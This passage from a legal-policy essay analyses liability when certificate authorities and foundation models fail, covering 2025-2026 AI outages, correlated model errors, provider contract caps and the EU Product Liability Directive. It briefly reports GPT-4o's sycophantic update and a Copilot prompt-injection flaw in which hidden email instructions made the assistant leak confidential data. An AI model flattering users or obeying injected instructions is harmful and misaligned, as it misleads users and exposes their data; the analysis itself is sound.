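Heavy liability would probably do little more to deter a small authority than the threat of removal already does. Removal destroyed DigiNotar's business, and liability could not have taken more than the company owned. Liability could matter more for a large authority such as Symantec, which sold its certificate business for hundreds of millions of dollars after Google's announcement and so could have paid substantial compensation.

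Removal can also punish the wrong people, because it affects whoever owns the authority at the time, while liability can follow those who made the bad decisions. DigiNotar's sellers had ignored warnings in 2009, but VASCO owned the company by the time browsers removed it. The sellers had to return the money only because of a promise in the sale contract.

The threat of removal from browsers also gives an authority a strong reason to hide a break-in. DigiNotar kept quiet for almost six weeks after it detected the hackers, while they used a false Google certificate against people in Iran. Heavy liability would create the same incentive. A rule could counter this by treating an authority more leniently if it reports a problem promptly, but browser makers cannot be very lenient with one whose certificates may be false.

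Certificate authorities have less protection against mistaken or unfair removal by a browser maker than by a regulator. DigiNotar's trustee challenged the Dutch regulator's decision in court, and lost in Rechtbank Rotterdam's *ECLI:NL:RBROT:2013:CA1010* (2013). An authority has no similar way to appeal against Google, which also runs a certificate authority and so has to judge its own competitors. The EU has begun to limit browser makers' power with its 2024 revision of eIDAS, which requires browsers to recognise qualified website certificates and allows precautionary measures against them only for substantiated security concerns. This could protect honest authorities but also slow the removal of a dangerous one.

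The burden on innocent customers is harder to avoid. After DigiNotar's collapse, Dutch notaries and bailiffs asked a court to let them keep their certificates until they had new ones. The court refused on 27 September 2011, according to *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar*, the regulator ACM's later decision on the trustee's objection. The refusal was probably necessary because nobody could be sure which certificates were genuine.

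Authorities could set money aside to pay for replacement certificates. Customers would be easy to compensate because the authority knows who they are and the cost of a new certificate is easy to check. But the fund would have to be large. The Dutch state claimed €8.7 million, more than twice what VASCO had paid for DigiNotar, so DigiNotar could not have covered the claim alone. Authorities would probably have to share the cost, and none of the money would go to people like the Google users in Iran.

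## How one flaw in a foundation model reaches many users

People can lose money through a foundation model they never chose, just as they can through a careless certificate authority. Suppose a software firm in Dublin, the deployer, sells an accounting app with an assistant that answers tax questions, using a model it rents from a provider through a cloud platform. A shop owner, the downstream user, asks the assistant when her tax return is due. It gives the wrong date, and she pays a €300 penalty and may not know whose model produced the answer.

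### Who can see and change what

| | Can see | Can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | How it trained the model, errors on its servers and, within its privacy rules, what users send | The model and the software that runs it |
| Cloud platform | Traffic and faults on its own machines | The machines and the network |
| Deployer | Its instructions to the model, its customers' questions and the answers | Its instructions, data and checks, and which model it uses |
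| Downstream user | The answer | Whether to act on it |

A model can reach users by several routes, so a fault can affect one route but not the others. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company sells Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and runs it on three makes of chip.

Stanford Law School's *The Foundry Problem* separates structural defects, which arise when the provider first trains the model, from instructional defects, which a deployer adds through further training, its instructions or an unsuitable use of the model. It argues that the provider should be responsible for structural defects because deployers cannot repair them. Deployers can still work around some of them. The Dublin firm, for example, could take filing dates from an official table instead of relying on the model. But the firm can only work around a defect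 it knows about, and it cannot see how the provider trained the model.

Recent figures on how business use is split among AI providers are scarce. Rootly, which sells software for managing outages, put Claude's share of business adoption at 32% and OpenAI's at 25% in a post about faults in 2025. Those shares have probably changed since then, but if they are still roughly right, a fault at either company could affect a quarter or more of business use.

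### Outages in July and September 2026

Early on 25 July 2026, OpenAI made a configuration change that was incompatible with an internal service that logins depended on. As a result, some users got errors from ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API, which deployers' software uses to access the models. Engineers reversed the change after about 50 minutes. According to OpenAI (2026), a separate bug then stopped them from blocking the change properly, and an automated system installed it again an hour and a half later, causing another 34 minutes of errors.

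Two days earlier, the fault had been with a company that supplies OpenAI's infrastructure. During routine network maintenance, the supplier's system extended the work to devices that should have been excluded. The supplier's automatic defences against cyberattacks later blocked legitimate traffic as well. OpenAI (2026) reported that full recovery took nearly seven hours from the first errors.

Customers could do little but wait. In *Service Restored* (2026), the University of Colorado's IT office passed on OpenAI's explanation and told people to try again in a few minutes. A deployer can't rely on the provider's public figures to prove how long its own service was down. In *Users may encounter issues logging in or creating an account* (2026), OpenAI warns that its availability figures are averages across all customers and that an individual customer's may differ.

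On 3 September, several providers failed within hours of each other. Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok began returning errors at about 6:30 a.m. Pacific time, and ChatGPT followed at about 7:43. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that the three outages overlapped for 93 minutes. That figure is on the high side, because OpenAI applied a fix after about half an hour and then had more errors later.

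OpenAI blamed its outage on a routing error, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI said that its Memphis data centre had failed, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI (Engadget, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026), so a common cause for the Claude and Grok outages is plausible. Nobody had confirmed one when Xinhua published *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) the next day.

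ChatGPT's trouble may have been a coincidence. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* (2026) reports that some people suggested users locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded it. A routing error doesn't sound like overload, though it may not explain the second period of trouble. Overload is still a real risk. In *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, Tauschek (2026) warns that software which automatically retries or switches provider can swamp the remaining service just as everyone needs it.

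He also gives an earlier case in which buying from two companies did not protect against a shared fault. In June 2025, a faulty update disrupted Google Cloud for about three hours. Cloudflare, a separate internet company, lost several services for almost two and a half hours because they relied on storage that failed in the Google outage.

Serious disruptions seem to be getting more common. The network-testing company Ookla counted days on which a service drew more than ten times its usual number of user complaints. Across four AI apps, the number of such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, but some of the rise reflects growth in use, since Claude had far fewer users and hardly any complaints in early 2025.

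### A change of behaviour, a loss of quality and a security flaw

A flaw in a foundation model can be less obvious than an outage. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

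OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. The standard test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

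The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. The company had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. Someone who quit a job that weekend on ChatGPT's encouragement would have had no reason to suspect that the model had changed.

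Anthropic had a slower and less noticeable failure in August and September 2025, when three bugs in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse.

- From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. After a routine change on 29 August, the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, a bad setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code.
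- Also from late August, a new piece of code exposed a hidden bug in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips. The model sometimes dropped the most likely next word.

A deployer's losses depended partly on where it had bought the model. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The first bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The other two bugs affected neither platform.

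Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic began deploying a fix for the first bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared.

A security flaw in an AI assistant can affect all its customers at once. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the assistant could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak confidential information, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft said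 it knew of no customer harmed by the flaw. Its central control of Copilot had exposed every customer, but also let it protect them all with one repair on its own servers, which Estonia could not do for 750,000 flawed identity cards.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A deployer can spread its risk across providers only if their models fail on different occasions. This worked well for the 2025 server bugs, because the faults were in Anthropic's own systems and would not have affected a rival's model. It works less well for wrong answers, because providers train their models on much of the same material.

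*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would have produced 33%. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

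Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are plausible enough that even unrelated models would tend to pick them. Two other results matter more for a deployer. Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers adjusted for company, design and size. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only two percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and seven on the larger, so changing suppliers would have removed little of the overlap.

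Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 cases with a known correct choice. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

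To see what that means for switching, take two models that each get 80 of 1,000 questions wrong.

- If their errors were independent, both would fail on 1,000 × 0.08 × 0.08 questions, or about 6.
- A correlation of 0.56 adds 1,000 × 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 41, which brings the total to roughly 48.

A deployer that switched from one model to the other would avoid 32 errors, keep 48 and add 32 new ones. Using all three models together also helps less than it seems to, because they share many errors. A standard formula for the number of independent opinions in a group gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

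The frontier models' errors correlated only weakly (0.07) with those of smaller, freely downloadable models. But the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they would make poor replacements.

Choosing a model from a different family does not guarantee much protection either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open models on true and false statements, using small classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, both models in a pair accepted a false statement 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, the rates were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. Mixing families did make errors less correlated, but each model's own error rate mattered at least as much.

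Selecting models carefully gives somewhat better results. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models construct their answers to open-ended questions. They used that measure to choose groups of five models, which answered ten sets of test questions by majority vote. The chosen groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

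Some results are more encouraging about adding a second provider. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's deviations and Gemini's, although the deviations of most other models it tested were strongly correlated. For software, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites, combining models delivered less than half the gain expected if they failed independently. The benefit of a second provider clearly depends on the task, so a deployer would have to test it on its own tasks.

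Shared errors can also leave a person with nowhere else to apply. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 employers each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of that gap is legitimate, because good rankings should agree about who is unsuited to a job.

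Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes such exclusion more likely, and conclude that critics have exaggerated the harm. They ask whether shared algorithms are bad overall, whereas a compensation scheme has the narrower problem that a shared error produces many claimants at once, even if the average person is no worse off.

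### Proving what went wrong

To recover her €300, the shop owner would have to show what the assistant told her and why it was wrong. A bank's ledger records each payment's amount, time and accounts, whereas a saved AI answer shows what the model wrote but not what caused it.

A model's name does not identify its version. "GPT-4o" referred to different versions on 23 and 26 April 2025, and OpenAI admitted that it had said too little about its changes in its release notes. Even an exact version number would not have identified the requests affected by Anthropic's bugs, because the model was the same and the fault depended on which server handled the request, which only the provider could have known.

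The deployer can keep questions and answers, and the user can save a screenshot. The provider may have copies too, but privacy rules can keep its engineers from reading them. Anthropic said its privacy controls had made the 2025 bugs harder to investigate, particularly when users had not reported the conversation. A rule that made providers keep and search everything would help claimants but reduce everyone's privacy.

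Asking a model the same question again proves little, because models normally choose each word partly at random and their answers can differ when nothing is broken. Anthropic's third bug was even harder to diagnose, because it came and went depending on what else the computer was doing and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The company suspected that the bug affected Sonnet 4 but never reproduced it on that model.

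The deployer may also have caused the mistake. The Dublin firm might have given the assistant last year's tax calendar, or told it to always answer confidently. A fair test would be to ask the model the shop owner's question many times, with and without the firm's instructions and data. This is possible only if the firm has kept those instructions and data as they were that day, and the provider has kept the old version of the model available.

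Statistics alone would rarely settle a claim. Suppose that 5% of normal answers are wrong and that a server bug raises this to 20%. If the bug affects 0.8% of requests, then of every 100,000 answers, 160 wrong ones come from affected servers and 4,960 from unaffected ones. The chance that a user's wrong answer came from an affected server is about 3%. Even if the bug affects 16% of requests, as it did in Anthropic's worst hour, the chance is only 43%, which is below the "more likely than not" standard that many courts apply. The provider's routing records could show which server handled the request, so it matters a great deal who has to produce them. Even if the records show that the server was affected, a quarter of the wrong answers from such servers would have been wrong without the bug.

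### Whether a foundation model is infrastructure

The payment, identity and certificate rules all rest on the assumption that people depend on one service and cannot easily protect themselves from its faults. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester told ITPro that AI is becoming "operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on". The July outages support that view, since one setting at OpenAI disrupted its consumer app, its coding tool and its deployers' products at the same time. The flattery update also supports it, since it changed the advice millions of people received over a single weekend.

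The most obvious difference is that a deployer can buy another model, while a Brazilian shop can't replace Pix with a rival system that its customers' banks also use. But the deployer has to prepare in advance. Ticong notes that an app connected to one provider won't switch automatically unless someone has built that in, and Tauschek advises companies to test a backup on their real tasks because models are not interchangeable. A well-prepared deployer can keep running through most outages. The shop owner can't switch models within the app, and she can't tell whether the Dublin firm has prepared.

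People also use foundation models for far more varied purposes than payment systems. The same flaw might spoil a birthday poem, delay a programmer by an hour and lead to a patient getting the wrong dose. Fixed compensation like India's ₹100 a day works because a late payment is much the same for everyone, but no single sum would suit all three of these harms.

Finally, users can judge what a model tells them. Someone whose bank transfer fails has no decision to make, but the shop owner could have checked the date on the tax authority's website. It is reasonable to expect her to check one important date. It is less reasonable when the product's selling point is that she need not check, and it makes little sense for AI agents that make payments or change files before anyone reads what they have done. Tauschek points out that an agent that fails midway may leave behind several minutes of half-finished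 changes.

The comparison with infrastructure is therefore strongest for outages, security flaws and faulty updates, because the provider controls the cause and one event affects many people in a similar way. An ordinary wrong answer like the shop owner's fits the comparison least, because the error may have come from the model, the Dublin firm's data or chance.

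## What contracts with AI providers leave for the customer

When a fault clearly starts with an AI provider, the customer's first claim is under its contract with that provider. The main standard contracts are OpenAI's services agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the customer agreement of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which offers many companies' models through its Bedrock platform. All three limit the customer's recovery to about a year's fees, and none covers lost profits in an ordinary outage.

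| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months for the service at fault |
| Lost profits | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Uptime promise | None by default; 99.9% for some customers who buy capacity in advance | None by default | 99.9% a month on Bedrock |
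| Credit for an outage | None by default | None by default | 10%, 25% or 100% of the month's charges |
| Outside claims the provider will cover | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |

OpenAI's liability limits do not apply if it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, shows that the 1 January 2026 version of OpenAI's terms keeps this exception to the cap. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but they limit liability only as far as the law allows, and some legal systems do not let a company escape liability for gross negligence.

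Few customers get an uptime promise from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes the default service as "best-effort availability", and Anthropic no longer sells the tier with a 99.5% uptime target. The company reported about 99.05% availability for its API over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, according to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026).

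OpenAI promises 99.9% uptime only to enterprise customers who reserve capacity for at least 30 days. *Scale Tier for API Customers* lists the smallest purchase at $9,000 for GPT-5.4 and $22,500 for GPT-5.5, so a firm that spends $10,000 a month could afford the promise only on an older model. *Reserved Tier for API Customers* limits this option to models released before GPT-5.6. OpenAI may also give some enterprise customers credits when a model responds too slowly, but its *Fast mode FAQ* rules out any speed guarantee for GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode.

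### A $500,000 day

Suppose a firm has paid a provider $10,000 a month for a year, and a 24-hour outage costs it $500,000. Of this, $400,000 is lost profit, $60,000 is staff overtime and $40,000 is the cost of hiring a substitute service at short notice.

| Contract | Likely result | Most the firm could get without proving gross negligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Nothing | $100,000 |
| Anthropic | Nothing | $60,000 |
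| AWS | $2,500 credit | $2,500 credit |

Under the OpenAI and Anthropic contracts, the firm would probably recover nothing, because it must first show that the provider broke a promise, and the standard terms do not promise any level of uptime. OpenAI does promise that its services will broadly match their documentation. If the firm could show that OpenAI broke that promise, it might recover the overtime and the substitute service as direct losses. These total less than the $120,000 cap, so the exclusion of lost profits matters more here than the cap. Anthropic also excludes the cost of substitute services, which leaves only the overtime.

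AWS accepts no liability for unavailability beyond its service credits. The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* sets the credit at 10% of the month's charges if uptime falls below 99.9%, 25% below 99%, and 100% below 95%. A one-day outage in a 30-day month leaves uptime at 96.7%, so a firm that pays $10,000 a month and loses $500,000 in the outage would get a $2,500 credit, or half a cent for each dollar lost. The outage would have to last more than 36 hours for the firm to get a credit for the full month's charges.

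The credit can be smaller still, because AWS treats any five-minute period in which the customer made no requests as fully available. If the firm uses the model for only seven hours a day, its uptime for the month is just above 99%, and it gets $1,000. The firm must send AWS the times of the failures and its own records of them by the end of the second billing cycle after the outage. AWS normally applies the credit to future Bedrock bills, so a firm that leaves because of the outage may be unable to use it.

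This formula counts only requests that return a server error code, so it does not cover wrong answers. A chatbot that gives the wrong tax deadline all day would score 100%. AWS also excludes problems caused by software that leads to repeated model crashes or an "inoperable model", which could rule out credits for some faults that affect every user of a model.

Customers who buy Claude through Amazon are still bound by Anthropic's terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller and reproduces its contract, including the same 12-month cap. But AWS itself sells the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

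A cap based on fees has little to do with the harm an outage can cause. If the firm had signed up only a month before the outage, its cap would be $10,000. If it switched to a model that cost half as much, its cap would eventually halve, but a day without the service would cost it just as much as before.

### When the firm's own customers lose money

None of these contracts gives the firm's customers a claim against the provider. Customers can claim from the firm under their own contracts with it, which may also cap what the firm owes. They could try to sue the provider in tort, but the firm might then have to reimburse the provider for what the suit costs it.

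The OpenAI and AWS contracts contain uncapped indemnities, in which the customer promises to cover what the provider has to pay because of an outsider's claim. OpenAI's customers must cover claims related to the products they build on its models. AWS customers must cover claims about their users' use of the service and disputes with those users.

If 2,000 of the firm's customers each won $250 from OpenAI over a product the firm had built, OpenAI could ask the firm for $500,000 plus reasonable legal fees. The firm could recover at most $120,000 on its own ordinary claim against OpenAI. The firm might resist paying if OpenAI had caused the harm, but the indemnity has no express exception for that.

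Anthropic asks the customer for a narrower indemnity, which covers claims related to data that the customer or its users supply, or to use that breaks certain rules. The indemnity does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of the contract or the law. Because every answer from a model responds to something a user typed, the parties could disagree about which claims relate to the user's data.

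The providers' own indemnities cover a different risk, such as a publisher suing a deployer because a model's output copied a book. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, excludes output that the customer has modified or combined with another company's products. Many deployers do this when they build an app, so the protection may be narrower than it looks. Anthropic has a similar exclusion.

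Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic caps its indemnity for output that infringes intellectual property, which shows that providers can accept unlimited liability for third parties' claims. A provider has good reason to take on this risk because it chooses its training data and can defend many similar copyright claims together. It also controls its servers, but it does not offer to cover the losses of a deployer's customers when those servers fail.

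Under OpenAI's terms, users are responsible for purchases its AI agents make on their behalf and should report errors promptly to their bank or payment provider. The bank's refund rules may then matter more to the user than the AI contract, even if the model caused the mistake.

### CrowdStrike and Delta

The best-known test of such clauses comes from outside AI. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty update that crashed what Microsoft estimated were 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

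Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It told investors that it had lost $380 million in revenue and spent an extra $170 million, but saved $50 million on fuel, for a total cost of $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that Delta had been slower than other airlines to recover, and that its contract with Delta limited its liability to single-digit millions of dollars, which is less than 2% of Delta's loss.

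Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, bringing tort claims as well as a contract claim because a tort claim might let it escape the contract's limits on liability. CrowdStrike relied on the economic loss rule, which generally stops a company from treating the other party's breach of contract as a tort in order to recover more money. Without the rule, a liability cap would mean little, because almost any failure to deliver a working product can be described as carelessness. The rule does not apply if the defendant also broke a duty that the law imposes regardless of the contract.

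In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass, along with a narrower version of its fraud claim. Georgia law forbids people to interfere with a computer without authority, whether or not they have a contract with its owner. Delta said it had turned off automatic updates and never authorised this one.

Gross negligence in Georgia means a lack of even slight care. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike had not tested the update on a single computer, and that one test would have revealed the fault. That is a much more serious accusation than failing to catch an obscure bug.

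At that stage the judge had to assume that Delta's allegations were true, so her decision does not show that Delta should win. She did not decide whether CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent, whether the cap would hold, or how much of the loss Delta could have avoided by recovering faster.

An AI customer would find it harder to use the same route. A trespass claim makes little sense when a provider's servers stop, because nothing has entered the customer's computers. It might fit if an AI agent deleted files it had no permission to touch. Gross negligence is the more general exception, but it is difficult to prove. OpenAI's bad configuration change in July 2026 might have been careless, but the company's engineers reversed it within an hour, so a court would be unlikely to find that OpenAI failed to take even slight care.

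Delta's passengers had a contract with the airline but none with CrowdStrike. US rules entitled passengers whose flights were cancelled to a refund if they chose not to travel, but not to cash for lost time. Delta offered to reimburse some costs, such as hotels and meals. In May 2025 a federal judge in Atlanta let some passengers pursue refund claims against Delta and dismissed other claims. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a case that passengers had brought against CrowdStrike, ruling that federal airline law overrode their claims under state law.

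### The case for leaving it to contract

A serious argument for these clauses is that only the customer knows whether it is using the model to write birthday poems or to run an airline's booking desk. The customer can also decide how much insurance or backup is worth buying.

Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers who each pay $120,000 a year. A day's outage would cost ten of them $500,000 each and the other 990 only $1,000 each, a total of $5.99 million. If the provider expected one such day a year and had to pay for all the losses, it would need to charge each customer about $5,990 more a year. The 990 would be paying that for $1,000 of protection. They would pay less if they accepted a cap on the provider's liability and the other ten made their own arrangements to cover their losses.

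The argument works best for large, well-informed deployers that suffer ordinary outages. Each of its premises is weaker elsewhere.

A deployer can estimate what an hour of downtime costs. It is much harder to estimate the cost of a subtle fault that makes some answers worse for a month, especially if nobody notices it. The deployer also knows less than the provider about how likely a fault is. Past uptime figures help it judge the likelihood of outages but reveal little about how carefully the provider tests its updates.

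Customers can buy insurance, but a policy may not pay quickly. Southwest Airlines had insurance against system failures when its computers failed in July 2016, and it put its losses at more than $77 million. One insurer, Liberty, refused to pay its share, arguing that costs such as vouchers and refunds came from Southwest's own decisions about how to treat its customers. A lower court agreed. In January 2024, seven and a half years after the failure, a federal appeals court ruled that such costs could still count as losses caused by the failure, and sent the case back. A small software firm, unlike Southwest, might not survive such a long wait for the money.

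Customers can arrange a backup, and they are better placed to do so than anyone else. A backup is the most useful protection against an outage at one provider, but it is less useful if several providers fail together or their models make the same mistake.

Customers pay less for a service with capped liability because competition should make providers pass on at least some of the saving, though it is hard to say how much. Customers can't use the standard contracts to compare prices with and without a cap. OpenAI's 99.9% uptime tier comes close to a priced alternative, but the price also covers faster responses and reserved capacity, so customers can't tell from it how much the uptime promise alone is worth.

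Some customers can negotiate better terms, but a small deployer usually has to accept the standard ones. Redress Compliance describes a global financial firm that obtained an uptime agreement after a four-hour outage, though this is a single example from a consultancy that sells help with such negotiations. Shopping around among these three companies would not get a small deployer a better cap, since all three limit liability to 12 months' fees. Such terms are also common in other industries. ConductAtlas found clauses in the same broad category at 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks.

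Even the US government's version of the OpenAI contract keeps the cap, so the government cannot recover more for an ordinary outage than it paid in the previous year. The government's purchasing agency approved the text in April 2026, and OpenAI's reseller Carahsoft publishes it. It lifts the cap for fraud and for death or injury caused by negligence, and removes compulsory arbitration and the customer's duty to indemnify. Some of these changes reflect federal law, which generally stops agencies from promising to cover unlimited losses, so they are weak evidence of bargaining power.

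Downstream users can be harmed by a failure without having agreed to the AI provider's terms. A Dublin firm that offers a tax app can accept a low liability cap in return for a cheaper model, but a shop owner who relies on the app has no say in that choice. The firm may also spend too little on backup, because some of the losses will fall on her. Anthropic's terms require deployers to warn users not to rely on factual answers without checking them. A warning could help her avoid a mistake, but it gives her no way to recover a €300 penalty.

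Contracts can provide compensation for people who have no direct agreement with the firm at fault. The card networks' rules do this for banks after a shop loses card data. An AI provider could agree to pay a set amount for each affected user and require the deployer to pass it on. Under the OpenAI and AWS terms, the deployer instead has to protect the provider from claims by the deployer's users.

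## What liability law offers people harmed by a faulty model

A downstream user who never signed an AI provider's contract may still be able to sue the provider under the general law. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, imposes strict liability for defective products, so a manufacturer has to pay even if it was careful. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product.

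The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or the provider's servers, and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. It excludes free and open-source software developed and supplied outside of business, but a company that builds such software into something it sells is liable for the software's defects.

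Information is not a product, so a reader can't use the directive against the publisher of an e-book with a mistake in it. It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer also counts as information, and courts will have to decide. A provider could argue that a wrong dose in an answer is like a misprint in a medical textbook. The stronger argument is probably that software which produces dangerous answers is itself unsafe, since the directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from a product they designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour.

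### Proving a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A model that is slow or writes badly is not defective in this sense. Warnings don't make an unsafe product safe, so a provider could not rely only on a notice telling users to check important answers.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Most people could not do this for an AI model, so the directive gives them some help. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must also presume some facts, unless the manufacturer disproves them:

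- It presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned.
- It presumes that the defect caused the damage if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if they are likely but too difficult to prove, for example because of technical complexity.

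Suppose a faulty update makes a health chatbot recommend ten times the normal dose of a medicine, and a patient ends up in hospital. She does not have to explain how the model works. If the provider refuses to hand over its tests of the update, the court will presume that the chatbot was defective.

A court can find a product defective without examining it if another product from the same production series has already been proven defective. If judges treat a version of a model as a production series, one successful case could spare thousands of other patients from having to prove the same defect.

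A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if a software update under its control caused the defect. The manufacturer also owes no less if a hacker exploited a weakness in the product.

A third defence remains, and it could matter a lot for AI. A manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Providers often can't explain why a model fails, but that alone should not be enough, because testing can reveal a dangerous behaviour that nobody can explain. Member states may exclude this defence, and Finland will continue to do so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

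### The deployer and the model provider

If a Dublin firm builds a health chatbot on a model it rents, the firm is the manufacturer of the product and the model's provider is the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model made the chatbot defective, a patient harmed by it can claim the full amount of her loss from either of them. If she lost €50,000, she could collect all of it from the provider even if the firm had gone bankrupt.

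The provider can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the chatbot's design, for example if the firm had instructed the model never to mention maximum doses. If the provider is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU, though it is not obvious who imports a model that runs on American servers.

Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes the patient, and national law can't set a ceiling either. A cap in the contract between the two companies may still affect how they share the cost. If the firm pays the patient €50,000 and the contract caps its claims against the provider at €10,000, the firm may have to bear the other €40,000. The directive expressly allows small software suppliers to agree with their business customers that the customers won't seek repayment from them. It has no such provision for large suppliers,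 so the firm might be able to challenge the cap.

### Which losses count

The directive allows only individuals to claim compensation. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the loss of data that was not used for work.

| What happens | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
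| --- | --- |
| A wrong dose puts a patient in hospital and she loses two weeks' pay | Yes, including the pay |
| An AI agent deletes a family's only copies of its photos | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| An AI agent deletes a shop's accounts | No, because the data was professional |
| A tax assistant gives the wrong date and the user pays a €300 penalty | No, because the loss is purely financial |
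| An outage costs a shop a day's sales | No, for the same reason |
| A chatbot leaks someone's medical records | No, but data protection law may help |

The usual harm when shared digital infrastructure fails is pure economic loss, which the directive does not cover. The patient can recover lost pay because it follows from an injury, but the shop owner with the tax penalty gets nothing. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people, but not for the money the agent loses.

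Victims keep any rights they have under national law. The new rules do help people with small claims by dropping the old exclusion of the first €500 of property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

### Late laws and a withdrawn proposal

Each member state has to turn the directive into national law, and many are late. With less than four months to go before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven (including Ireland) had taken early steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October. Januschewsky reports that the Austrian parliament's website still showed no government bill as of 4 December.

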